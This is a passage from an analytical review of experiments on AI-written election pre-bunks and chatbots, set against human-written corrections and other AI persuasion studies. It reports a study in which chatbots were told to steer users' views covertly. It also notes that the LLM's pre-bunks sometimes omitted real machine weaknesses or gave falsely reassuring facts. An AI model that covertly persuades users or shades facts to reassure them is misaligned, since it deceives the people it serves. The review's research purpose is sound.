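| Rumor confidence, right after | −0.61 | −0.30 | +0.31 (0.18) |
| Rumor confidence, after the election | −0.31 | −0.18 | +0.13 (0.25) |
| National election confidence, right after | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.18 (0.12) |
| National election confidence, after the election | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.18 (0.23) |

The article did better on rumor confidence and the chatbot on election confidence, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The article's immediate advantage on rumor confidence comes close. The article's failure to raise election confidence is probably partly due to chance, because the August articles raised it by about 0.19 points and the estimate here is too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size.

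The comparison is uncertain mainly because of the 90/10 split. Only 624 people were in the article group, and half of them read a placebo, so a difference in rumor confidence had to be at least 0.5 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than the chatbot's effect. Splitting the same 5,432 people evenly would have reduced the standard error from 0.18 to about 0.11, which would have made a difference of 0.31 points clearly significant.

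Linegar and colleagues chose the split because they wanted a precise estimate for the chatbot, which they saw as the main way to deliver the pre-bunks, and they already had evidence from August on articles. That was a reasonable priority, but it left one of their preregistered questions largely unanswered.

The survey usually sent participants assigned to the chatbot to a separate website for the conversation, and 31% of them sent fewer than three messages. When the team excluded that 31% and anyone who spent less than five seconds on an article page, the immediate effect on rumor confidence grew to −0.463 points, and the effect after the election was −0.217. The effects on national election confidence were 0.177 immediately and 0.087 after the election.

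These figures roughly fit the assumption that people who barely chatted got no benefit. If the effect was 0.463 points among the 73% who remained in this analysis and zero among the rest, it would average about 0.34 across everyone, close to the actual 0.320. Under the same assumption, low engagement could explain roughly half of the chatbot's apparent disadvantage.

However, people chose whether to engage, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the engaged groups are comparable. Of those assigned to the placebo chatbot, 71% sent at least three messages, compared with 67% of those assigned to the pre-bunking chatbot. Among Republicans, the figures were 71% and 64%. The people who gave up on a conversation about election fraud may have been the hardest to persuade. If so, the results for engaged users overstate the chatbot's effect. An election office also can't make people keep chatting,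 so the results for everyone, engaged or not, are the better guide to practical use.

### Larger effects in other AI dialogues

The best-known experiments on AI dialogues found much larger effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to the study's data archive, belief in unrelated conspiracies fell too, much as the Caltech pre-bunks reduced belief in rumors they didn't cover.

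In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the method with a newer model, GPT-5.2. On a scale from 0 to 100, their dialogue reduced belief by 13 points more than an unrelated chat did. The immediate effect in the Caltech experiment would be about 3 points on that scale.

Some of the gap comes from who took part. Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their belief in their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher, and these people had more room to change their minds than the many voters who already doubted the Caltech rumors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans in the Caltech experiment started at about 7 out of 10 and their belief fell by no more than anyone else's.

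Participants in the conspiracy experiments described the theory in their own words and explained why they believed it, so the LLM could respond to their reasons. The Caltech chatbot instead started from a fixed article about a rumor assigned in the survey. Its users also read two articles arguing for the rumor before they rated it again, while Costello and colleagues measured belief right after the dialogue.

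### Does the conversation itself matter?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed parts of the dialogue to see which ones mattered. In one version, participants still explained their belief but got a single tailored message instead of a conversation. This version had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Halving the length of the replies or presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference. But when the researchers told the LLM to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard dialogue.

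Most of these comparisons could have missed moderate differences. For example, the experiment could reliably detect a loss of effectiveness from using a single message only if the loss was at least about a third. But the results fit the Caltech finding that a conversation adds little when people already have the relevant facts.

Other research has found a larger advantage for conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs could change the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. About 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month.

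The two sets of results may differ because of how much information the chatbots gave. The UK conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to convey far more information than 200 words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that LLMs were most persuasive when they made the most factual claims, while tailoring the argument to personal details helped only slightly. The Caltech team deliberately kept the information similar in both formats, which would remove most of this advantage.

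However, an election office shouldn't simply tell its chatbot to produce more facts. In the UK experiments, the methods that made LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate, and an election office's authority depends on its accuracy.

A chatbot has a clearer advantage when people arrive with their own questions. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide around the November 2024 election. The chatbot helped voters answer in-depth questions about the ballot measures. The study tested knowledge, not belief in rumors, but it suggests that chatbots could be good at answering specific questions that a fixed article leaves out.

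The effect doesn't seem to depend on people trusting a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human. In *Just the Facts*, people with less trust in AI changed their minds less, but belief still fell by almost 11 points among those with fairly low trust. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence, but it's doubtful that they could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI could beat even elite debaters.

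### Getting people to talk

All of these experiments recruited people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject has to come up naturally. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and told some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever there was an opening. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

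Covert persuasion is very different from an official pre-bunk, but both face a similar problem in reaching people. Four in ten participants in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Elections also rarely come up in chatbot conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

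People who ask a chatbot about voter rolls are probably more interested in politics than most voters, and may have firmer opinions. An article in a local newspaper or a county mailing can reach people who would never have asked. On the current evidence, an office that can afford only one format should choose the article, and add a chatbot if it wants to handle follow-up questions.

A simpler compromise would be to ask voters why they find a rumor convincing and then generate one short article in reply. *Just the Facts* used a single message much like this, although for people who already believed a conspiracy theory. The article would address each voter's own doubts without a long conversation, but every voter would get a different text that nobody had checked.

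## How does it compare with other ways of countering election rumors?

The Caltech team never tested a human-written pre-bunk, so any comparison has to draw on other researchers' experiments. Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024), in *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, reviewed tests of nine kinds of intervention. The experiments most useful for comparison used the same facts as the Caltech tool, dealt with one of the same rumors, or measured both belief in a rumor and confidence in elections.

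### Pre-bunks from the same fact sheet

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues wrote pre-bunks from CISA's *Rumor vs. Reality* page, which the Caltech team later gave to Claude. Their pre-bunks are therefore the closest human-written counterpart to the Caltech articles. Their paper, *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (*Science Advances*, 2025), reports three experiments.

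The first involved 3,772 Americans in the weeks before the 2022 midterms. One group read an introductory article about false rumors, then four short articles on the safeguards for mail ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter lists, each opening with a forewarning. A second group read "credible source corrections", in which people speak against their own party's interest. These described Republican governors who certified Joe Biden's wins, Republican judges who rejected Donald Trump's lawsuits, and Trump's attorney general. A third group read placebo articles on subjects like hiking and sauces.

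The second experiment repeated this design with 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023, a few weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed government buildings. The pre-bunks used facts from Brazil's election court, and most of the credible sources were Bolsonaro's allies, including his son.

| Share who agreed, right after reading | Placebo | Credible sources | Pre-bunks |
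|---|---|---|---|
| US: Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| US Republicans: the same | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazil: confident in the 2022 vote count | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Brazil, the third most favorable to Bolsonaro: the same | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| Brazil: false statements about elections are accurate | 29.4% | 27.3% | 23.6% |

In the United States the two approaches did about equally well overall. The Republican sources were better at persuading people that Biden had won, which was the subject of their statements, while the pre-bunks did more to reduce belief that fraud was common in 2020. The pre-bunks had a clearer advantage in Brazil, where they lowered all four measures of belief in fraud and the credible sources lowered only one. Carey and colleagues suggest that the Brazilian statements were less compelling because politicians had made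 them so soon after the election, whereas the American ones could draw on concluded court cases.

An election office can combine the two. The Caltech template accepts any facts its users supply, so an office could add statements by Republican officials to the fact sheet.

It's harder to say whether the human-written pre-bunks worked better than Claude's, because the human-written ones were tested under more favorable conditions. Participants read five articles instead of one and had to answer a question about each, rereading it up to twice if they got the answer wrong. They didn't then read an article promoting a rumor, because the researchers thought it unethical to show people uncorrected misinformation. Carey and colleagues therefore measured how far facts can shift existing beliefs. The Caltech team mostly measured how well a pre-bunk holds up against a new argument minutes later, which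 is arguably a harder test.

The two teams found a similar pattern over time. When Carey and colleagues surveyed the Americans again in December 2022, those who had read the pre-bunks still thought fraud in 2020 was less common than the placebo group did. Their gains in confidence were no longer detectable, and neither were most effects of the credible sources. But none of the later effects differed significantly from the original ones, so the gains in confidence may not have faded faster than the effect on beliefs about fraud.

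### Does the forewarning help?

Every Caltech pre-bunk starts by warning readers about "politically motivated actors". The first American experiment used a very similar forewarning, telling readers that "some politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics to confuse voters". In January 2023 Carey and colleagues tested whether such a warning adds anything. They randomly assigned 2,030 participants from the first experiment to new pre-bunks with a forewarning, the same pre-bunks without one, or a placebo.

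| Share of participants | Placebo | With forewarning | Without forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed false statements about elections | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Republicans who believed them | 41.3% | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| Confident in the 2022 vote count | 86.8% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| Confident in the 2024 vote count | 84.5% | 86.4% | 85.5% |

Both versions greatly reduced belief in false statements, so the facts worked without a forewarning. The evidence that the forewarning did harm is weaker. Of six measures of election confidence and belief in fraud, the pre-bunks without a forewarning had a statistically significant effect on five, and those with one had a significant effect on none. But two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. When the researchers compared the two versions directly, they found a significant difference on only one of the six measures.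 The gap between 12.3% and 10.6% is also small enough to be chance, with only about 680 people in each group.

More worryingly, the forewarning significantly weakened the pre-bunks' effect on Republicans' belief in false statements, although this comes from one of several exploratory analyses of different groups. Carey and colleagues suspect that the warning reminded them of fact-checkers, whom most Republicans consider biased. In the Lucy Family Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections*, Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, said that people who are warned in a polarized environment "can become more skeptical of the message itself".

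The experiment is hard to apply to the Caltech template for two reasons. First, the group with the forewarning also read an extra introductory article with examples of false claims, so the difference may not come from the warning. Second, no rumor article followed, and if McGuire was right about threat, a forewarning should help most when an attack comes.

Spearing and colleagues, in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, did expose participants to a misleading article. It was about trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. In their second experiment, with 620 Americans, some participants first read a 301-word warning that AI tools can be biased and invent evidence. The warning named no errors in the article. It reduced the article's influence slightly, but the reduction was not statistically significant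 (p = 0.071, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time). A 77-word debunking shown after the article significantly reduced its influence (p = 0.008). The debunking said the article's evidence was largely incorrect and listed criticisms of the theory.

Debunking and warning people in advance did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.41). The warning also differed greatly from a Caltech pre-bunk, because it discredited the source and gave people no facts to use against the claims. Spearing and colleagues think participants may have become more suspicious without knowing enough economics to see what was wrong with the claims.

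Combining the warning with the debunking worked best. Among people who got both, the article's remaining influence was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The combination also did slightly better than debunking alone (p = 0.047). This is modest evidence that a warning can help when it comes with facts, although Carey and colleagues found the opposite for Republicans.

### How to test the forewarning

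The Caltech team could settle the question by randomly assigning voters to read either its existing pre-bunks or versions without the opening warning. The weakened dose, the refutation and the closing advice would stay the same. Some voters would then read a rumor article immediately, some at the recontact survey, and some not at all. Under McGuire's theory, the warning should help voters who read a rumor article more than those who don't. If Fogarty is right, it should make the pre-bunk less effective among Republicans in all three groups.

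The problem may be the phrase "politically motivated", which a Republican reader could easily take as an accusation against their own side. A third version could use a milder warning, such as "incorrect stories about voting often circulate before elections".

Each of the three reading conditions would need roughly 3,500 people to detect a difference of 0.2 points in rumor confidence, about as many as the trial of human editing described earlier. Since the main concern is about Republicans, this trial should probably recruit only Republicans at first.

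No experiment has yet shown that the forewarning makes a fact-based pre-bunk about elections more effective, so an election office writing for a mixed audience has little reason to keep it in its current form. The milder wording would be a reasonable compromise, because it still tells people that they may encounter something false.

### Explaining a slow count

The Caltech team's least successful pre-bunk was about the blue shift, but election officials have had more success with a related message. In *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024) tested a 40-second video in which the Arizona Secretary of State's office explained why accurate results take time.

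They recruited nearly 10,000 Americans in the spring of 2023 and randomly chose which of them would watch the video. Everyone then read a short, true account of Arizona's 2022 election for governor. For half of each group, the account also said that news agencies had taken six days to call the race. The table shows the share who trusted Arizona's election results "some" or "a lot".

| | Not told about the delay | Told about the delay |
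|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video | 69.1% | 64.1% |

News of the delay alone reduced trust by 6.5 percentage points, even though nobody mentioned fraud. The video recovered 3.9 of those points. The claim in the paper's abstract that the video "more than makes up for" the loss is therefore wrong, and the discussion of the results more accurately describes the recovery as partial.

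The word "inoculates" in the title is also a bit strong. Learning of a delay lowered trust by 5.0 points among people who had seen the video and by 6.5 points among those who hadn't, and Lockhart and colleagues found no evidence that the two drops differed. The video mostly raised trust by a similar amount whether or not people heard about a delay. That is still useful, especially among Republicans, whose trust fell by 9.6 points when they learned of the delay and rose by 7.5 points with the video.

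This doesn't show that officials explain slow counts better than Claude. Lockhart and colleagues measured trust in one state's elections right after a short factual statement, while the Caltech participants read an interview suggesting that a late batch of votes was impossible. Lockhart and colleagues also report no follow-up, so the gain in trust may have faded as quickly as it did in the Caltech experiment.

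However, the video shows where an LLM has little to add. Arizona's officials know that the count will be slow in every close election, so they can make one good video and use it for years. The Caltech tool's speed matters more for rumors that nobody could have predicted.

### Correcting one claim, or restoring trust in elections

The Caltech pre-bunks had a small lasting effect on belief in the rumors, but their effect on confidence in the national election disappeared. A conventional fact check had similarly mixed results. In *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024) studied a false claim by Kari Lake, who lost Arizona's 2022 election for governor. Lake and her allies said ballot-printing problems were part of a plot to suppress votes in conservative parts of Maricopa County.

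In December 2022, about a month after the claim appeared, the researchers showed half of 2,896 people an article adapted from an Associated Press fact check. The other half read about birdwatching. The fact check reduced the belief that only conservative areas had problems. The reduction was 0.27 points on a four-point scale at first and 0.11 points by January, so about 40% of the effect remained after one to two months, compared with 30% after one to two weeks in the Caltech experiment. These percentages are too imprecise to show that the fact check's effect lasted longer, but the effects of human-written corrections don't seem to fade any faster.

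Confidence in the 2022 national election didn't rise. The estimate was −0.025 points, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was +0.008. That limit equals about 0.03 points on Caltech's scale from 0 to 10, and the immediate effect of the Caltech pre-bunks was about six times as large.

Linegar and colleagues describe their results as in line with these, but the two studies agree only about the follow-up. The fact check never raised confidence, so there was no gain to fade. The design probably explains part of the difference, because people who read the AP fact check had not read a rumor article that lowered their confidence, so there was no drop to prevent. The fact check also covered just one county, and a person can accept that Lake was wrong about Maricopa and still think fraud is common elsewhere.

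Carey and colleagues call this missing step "extrapolation", which means updating a general belief after learning that a specific claim is false. They asked people about national elections immediately after asking about the Arizona claims, so people had a good opportunity to connect the two.

One recent experiment, however, suggests that facts can restore confidence in elections. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, gave conservative Republicans much more factual information in the four days before the 2024 election. Of the 871 participants, those in the treatment group worked through about 24 modules on subjects like non-citizen voting and how officials track ballots, and could take notes and ask an AI tutor for explanations. The control group took an equally demanding course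 on the three branches of government. The researchers rewarded both groups for learning the material but not for changing their minds.

On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the integrity of US elections rose by 9.6 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Among those who started below the midpoint, the difference was 14.7 points. Converted to Caltech's scale, the overall effect would be almost one point, more than four times the effect of the pre-bunks among Republicans. The effect was still present two weeks later, even though Trump had won in the meantime.

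The course differed from a pre-bunk in several ways, so it is unclear which one mattered. It was longer, it rewarded learning, and it debunked false claims from both parties, which may have made it seem fairer to Republicans than a single article against a Republican rumor. People who scored higher on the final quiz also changed their views more, which fits the idea that they were learning from the facts. But this correlation doesn't prove it, because good students may be more persuadable in general.

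The result weakens Linegar and colleagues' explanation that facts work on specific rumors but not on ingrained skepticism. Their pre-bunks may have contained too few facts. In Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* (2025), Nathan Walter, a communications scholar at Northwestern University, made a similar point about the pre-bunks in the American and Brazilian experiments: "Eating one protein shake doesn't counter all the cheeseburgers you had."

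Few voters would finish 24 modules without a reward. An LLM could draft the modules almost as easily as one article, but that does little to make this approach practical for an election office.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main results, including the Caltech team's second experiment, in which most participants used the chatbot. "Points" means points on the scale given, and "pp" means percentage points.

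| Intervention | Author of the text | Outcome | Effect right after | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-bunk, then a rumor article (Linegar and colleagues) | LLM | Belief in the rumor, 0–10 | −0.55 points | −0.17 after one to two weeks |
| The same | LLM | National election confidence, 0–10 | +0.19 points | Gone after one to two weeks |
| Pre-bunk, mostly by chatbot, then two rumor articles (Linegar and colleagues) | LLM | Belief in the rumor, 0–10 | −0.32 points | −0.20 after one to three weeks |
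| Five articles with a forewarning, US (Carey and colleagues, 2025) | Researchers, from CISA's facts | Biden was the rightful winner | +3.6 pp | Some beliefs about fraud still lower after one to two months |
| Republicans' statements, US (the same paper) | Researchers, from news and reports | Biden was the rightful winner | +4.3 pp | Mostly undetectable after one to two months |
| Four articles without a forewarning, US (the same paper) | Researchers, from CISA's facts | Belief in false statements | −8.9 pp | Not measured |
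| 40-second video (Lockhart and colleagues) | Arizona election officials | Trust in Arizona's results | +2.4 pp | Not reported |
| One fact check (Carey and colleagues, 2024) | Associated Press, adapted by researchers | Belief in the false claim, four-point scale | −0.27 points | −0.11 after one to two months |
| The same | The same | Confidence in the 2022 election, four-point scale | None detected | None detected |
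| 77-word debunking (Spearing and colleagues) | Researchers | Influence of a misleading article on economics | d = 0.36 | Not measured |
| About 24 modules (Stagnaro and colleagues) | Researchers, with an AI tutor | Belief in election integrity among Republicans, 0–100 | +9.6 points | Still present after two weeks |

The interventions can't be ranked by size because their effects are measured on different scales. A change in the share of people who agree depends on how many were close to the cutoff, so 3.6 percentage points can't be converted into points on a scale from 0 to 10. Cohen's d only partly solves the problem, because its value depends on which standard deviation is used. Carey and colleagues report a d of −0.26 for the fact check, close to Caltech's −0.23, but the Caltech figure shrinks to about −0.14 with the other choice of standard deviation.

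The order of reading affects the comparison just as much. In most of these experiments, people answered right after reading the correction instead of after reading an article arguing for the rumor, which makes the AI-written pre-bunks look weaker.

Finally, the studies were run at different times and with different people. In January 2023, after a fairly calm midterm, about half of the participants already had the highest possible confidence in the vote count, so no message could have raised theirs. The American experiments by Carey and colleagues also drew on the same panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate samples would be.

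None of the researchers compared human-written and LLM-written versions of the same message, so the larger effect of the 24 modules doesn't show whether people write better than LLMs. An LLM could also draft a fact check or the script for a 40-second video. An election office's choice between these formats depends more on whether voters have already heard the rumor and how long they are willing to read than on who writes the message.

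## Who decides what is false, and can a pre-bunk mislead?

In pre-bunking experiments, a drop in belief in a claim counts as a success. That makes sense only if the claim is false and people still believe true claims. Critics have doubts on both points, and the five Caltech articles give those doubts some support.

### Who gets to call a claim false?

Someone has to decide that a claim is false before anyone can pre-bunk it. The technology site Gizmodo, covering a 2022 study of pre-bunking videos, asked whether a government, a company like Google or a panel of academics should decide, and how any of them could keep people's confidence when so much misinformation feeds on distrust of official accounts. A voter who thinks election officials are corrupt won't be reassured that those officials have checked the claim.

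Gizmodo gives an example from the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when the US State Department announced that Russia was planning to release a staged video, with pyrotechnics and "crisis actors", to justify an attack. An Associated Press reporter openly doubted the claim, and the video never appeared. The warning may have made Russia drop the plan, or there may never have been a video, and the public couldn't tell which. The Caltech articles mostly avoid this problem because the rumors they addressed were already circulating and readers could look up the relevant laws and audits.

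Jon Roozenbeek, one of the lead researchers on the video study, told Gizmodo that "we're not telling people what's true and what isn't". That is a good answer for videos about techniques like scapegoating, but not for the Caltech tool, whose purpose is to tell people that particular claims are false. Three of its five pre-bunks call the claims "entirely false".

Linegar and colleagues reply in their chatbot paper that their approach "is not censorship of political expression" but information that helps people judge what they read. They are right that it isn't censorship, since nobody removes the rumor, and every participant in the experiments went on to read an article promoting it. But this doesn't answer Gizmodo's question, because an official can wrongly call a claim false without censoring anyone.

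The team's proposed delivery system could also look more intrusive than an article on a county website. In their June 2025 preprint, Linegar and colleagues describe a system that would find new rumors, write pre-bunks and send them to "susceptible people" who haven't seen the rumors yet. Social media companies could develop it with academics and government agencies. The system would still only add information, but a company would have to guess which users are susceptible, perhaps from their politics, and those users might resent the government and a platform singling them out for correction.

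The prompt template has a more practical weakness. The team instructs the model to write against "election misinformation" and gives it a rumor, but doesn't ask it to check whether the rumor is true or let it answer that a claim is partly right. Suppose a newspaper reports that a county misplaced 300 ballots, and the county clerk believes the report is wrong and enters it into the tool. The model would probably write a fluent article warning that politically motivated actors spread such stories. If the clerk was mistaken, the county would have discredited accurate reporting about its own error.

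A simple fix would be to have the model first compare each part of the claim with the fact sheet and refuse to write a pre-bunk if the facts don't settle the question. An election office would often be judging claims about its own work, so someone outside the office should also approve the list of rumors.

### Five rumors from one conservative outlet

All five rumor articles came from Breitbart, so the experiment tested only rumors that Republicans believed far more often than Democrats. That choice is defensible because these were among the most common election rumors in 2024, but the experiment does not show whether the template would work as well on a rumor that appeals to Democrats. A future test could use the claim, popular with some Democrats after the 2024 election, that Starlink satellites had altered the vote count.

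In the README, the team told the model that the project was nonpartisan, but the finished articles don't always read that way. In the blue-shift article's weakened dose, "patriot watchdog groups" demand action to "stop the steal", a slogan of Donald Trump's supporters in 2020. The dose in the voter-fraud article names Arizona Senate Republicans. A Republican reader could easily conclude that the "politically motivated actors" in the opening sentence are people like them.

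Yet Linegar and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between Republicans and Democrats, so the one-sided choice of rumors didn't stop the articles from working on Republicans. This doesn't show that the choice was fair, because an article can persuade people in both parties and still be part of a campaign that corrects only one of them. The experiment also didn't test Gizmodo's concern that people may distrust whoever judges what is false. The pre-bunks named no author or sponsor, whereas a real one would come from an election office that some voters distrust.

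### When a rumor contains some truth

The rumor article on hacking is largely about a real weakness in ballot-marking devices, which print a paper ballot after a voter chooses candidates on a screen. Some models print the candidates' names for the voter to check and a barcode for the scanner to count. Breitbart quoted an Associated Press report that a hacker could make the barcode differ from the names without voters ever knowing.

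Breitbart also quoted an order by Amy Totenberg, a federal judge, about Georgia's new voting system. She wrote that the system had serious security problems and that the risks were "neither hypothetical nor remote under the current circumstances". The article includes denials from both manufacturers, although Dominion mostly replied that several large counties had bought its system.

None of this is evidence that anyone changed an election result, and Breitbart didn't claim that it was. The team attached a much stronger claim to the article, the rumor that someone hacked or manipulated vulnerable technology and could change results without detection. A reader has to take several steps to get from the article to the rumor, and the table compares those steps with the pre-bunk.

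| Step | Rumor article | Pre-bunk |
|---|---|---|
| The machines have weaknesses | Barcodes that voters can't read; the judge's criticism | Machines go through strict testing and certification; no mention of barcodes |
| Someone could use them to change votes | Hackers broke into two older devices in under eight hours | Changing millions of votes undetected is "not realistic" |
| Someone did | Not claimed | CISA and other experts have found no evidence of manipulation that affected a result |
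| Nobody would notice | Not without an audit after the election | Audits would reveal large-scale manipulation |

The pre-bunk is strongest on the third step, which matters most for trusting a result. It even matches Breitbart on the importance of audits. But it doesn't distinguish between a system having weaknesses and someone having altered an election. Its weakened dose mentions meaningless diagrams of "supposed vulnerabilities", and it ends by advising care with "alarming claims about election technology vulnerabilities". A reader could conclude that the weaknesses, like the hacked election, are imaginary.

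The model's general advice wouldn't help much with the Breitbart article either. The advice was to be wary of anonymous sources and vast conspiracies, and to look for nonpartisan experts. A reader who follows it will find a news agency and a named federal judge, and may trust the article more.

The distinction between a weakness in voting machines and a hacked election matters to voters. In the placebo group, belief in the hacking rumor rose after people read an article that reports no hacked election. The pre-bunk prevented this rise, but the survey had no separate question about weaknesses in the machines. Some readers may have correctly rejected the idea that someone had altered an election, and others may have wrongly decided that the machines had no problems.

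One result suggests that ignoring the barcodes weakened the pre-bunk. Participants' confidence that officials would count their own ballot fell most for the hacking rumor, by 0.72 points with the placebo and 0.75 with the pre-bunk, before weighting. Someone who votes on such a machine has a specific reason to worry about their own ballot, and the pre-bunk didn't address it. The result could be chance, since each group had only a little over 400 people, but it is what one would expect if readers noticed the omission.

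A better pre-bunk would acknowledge the weakness and then explain why it doesn't show that an election was stolen. It could mention that security researchers and a judge have criticized barcode ballots, and that Georgia counted all 5 million of its 2020 ballots by hand. People counting by hand can read the names instead of the barcodes, so a mismatch large enough to change the result should have shown up. The count wouldn't detect a machine that also printed the wrong name, which is why voters need to check their printouts. Claude used the Georgia recount in the voting-machines pre-bunk but left it out of the hacking one, where it would have been more useful.

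The voting-machines pre-bunk has a similar problem. It calls claims of widespread "vote flipping" repeatedly debunked, but doesn't mention a real error in Antrim County, Michigan, that its rumor article describes. The first results there gave Joe Biden thousands of votes that belonged to Republicans. Officials later corrected the results, and the county went to Trump. The word "widespread" makes the pre-bunk's statement defensible, but a reader who remembers Antrim may think the author is hiding something. The pre-bunk could have explained that officials found and corrected the error, which is a good argument for trusting the count.

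The template encourages these omissions. Its only guideline about true content is to show how small any real discrepancy is, which doesn't help with a design flaw. Adding an instruction to begin the refutation with whatever the rumor gets right would make the articles more honest. It might make them more persuasive to skeptics too, though the team would have to test that.

### Better judgment or more doubt?

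A pre-bunk could also reduce belief in a false claim by making people doubt everything. Researchers therefore distinguish general skepticism from discernment, which is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A simple measure of discernment is people's average rating of true statements minus their average rating of false ones.

Suppose people rate how true they think some statements are on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows three ways a pre-bunk could lower belief in the false statements by one point.

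| | True statements | False statements | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pre-bunk | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| People judge better | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| People doubt everything equally | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| People doubt the truth even more | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Researchers who asked only about false statements would find the same success in all three cases, even though people in the last case have become worse at telling true from false.

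A pre-bunk may make readers more skeptical without protecting them much, as the warning about AI in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* did. According to the science news site Scimex, the same researchers found that a simple disclaimer like those on real AI platforms had no effect. The warning and the disclaimer both tell people to be careful without telling them what is wrong, much like the advice at the end of the Caltech pre-bunks. The facts in the middle of those pre-bunks should work better because they give readers a reason to reject one claim and not others.

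The evidence on technique videos is more encouraging. In the 2022 study that Gizmodo covered, researchers showed participants both manipulative and neutral posts, and people's ability to identify manipulation improved by about 5% on average. Biddlestone and colleagues also included both kinds of post when they surveyed 19,735 people in the EU. Their videos made people better at telling them apart, which general suspicion alone wouldn't do.

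A 2026 meta-analysis by Sander van der Linden, Almog Simchon and Stephan Lewandowsky pooled the results of earlier studies and found that inoculation improves people's ability to tell reliable information from unreliable information. Linegar and colleagues cite it in their chatbot paper, and it is probably the best single reply to the worry about skepticism. But van der Linden is also an author of both Caltech papers, so confirmation from researchers with less of a stake in inoculation would be valuable. An average across many interventions also can't show how these particular AI-written articles affect discernment.

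### Belief in true facts about elections

The Caltech team has some data on this because participants rated five true facts alongside the rumors. In the first version of their preprint, Linegar and colleagues report that the pre-bunks raised belief in these facts and that the effect lasted at least a week.

The paper doesn't give the size of the increase in belief in true facts in its text or regression tables. The journal abstract on WashU's site doesn't mention true facts, and Caltech lists them among the things the team measured without giving a result. The direction is still informative because the pre-bunks lowered belief in the rumors, so any rise in belief in the facts widened the gap between the two. The temporary gain in national election confidence relative to the placebo also counts against the idea that readers just became cynical about elections.

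Another possible explanation is that people became more trusting of elections in general. The rumors were all worrying, and the true facts were probably reassuring ones like those on CISA's website, since the team's data file lists them under "CISA Related Measures". Someone who became more trusting would therefore believe more of the facts and fewer of the rumors, without getting any better at telling true from false. A proper test would include all four kinds of statement in this table.

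| | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| True | Officials may need days to count mail ballots | Some scanners count barcodes that voters can't read |
| False | Nobody in Arizona mailed in a dead relative's ballot in 2020 | Late changes in the count are a sign of cheating |

The top-right and bottom-left boxes are the important ones. If a pre-bunk lowers people's belief that some scanners count barcodes, it has misled them, even if it has also made them trust elections more. The false reassuring statements also matter because Claude can write them itself, as it did in the voter-fraud article, where it reported only one vote in a dead person's name.

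The researchers could also check whether the pre-bunks affect how people judge other news. After the pre-bunk, they could repeat the survey's opening test on real and fake news with new headlines, to see whether people had become better judges or just more suspicious.

The chatbot experiment can't settle the question either. Belief in other rumors also fell, but those rumors were false too, so general doubt about any story of election fraud would have produced the same result.

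### Copying the weakened dose without the refutation

Another risk is that someone could copy the weakened dose and leave out the refutation. The blue-shift article is the easiest to misuse. Its dose opens with "BREAKING: Massive Vote Dump Overnight Flips Election!" and continues as a complete news item about 500,000 votes that arrived at 3 a.m., all for one candidate. Someone could post a screenshot of those lines on election night. If a county had published the article, the screenshot might include the county's logo.

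The other four doses are harder to misuse because they mostly present the rumor as a claim, using phrases like "might claim" and "supposed". For example, a screenshot of the hacking dose would look odd as a news story because it describes what a whistleblower "might" say.

The template has several safeguards, but not all of them work when someone copies the dose of misinformation. The main one requires a refutation immediately after the dose, but someone can crop it out of a screenshot. Leaving out real names and places keeps the dose from accusing anyone specific, but it also lets a copied story fit any state where officials are still counting. Exaggeration should make the story less believable to careful readers, though it could also make it more tempting to share.

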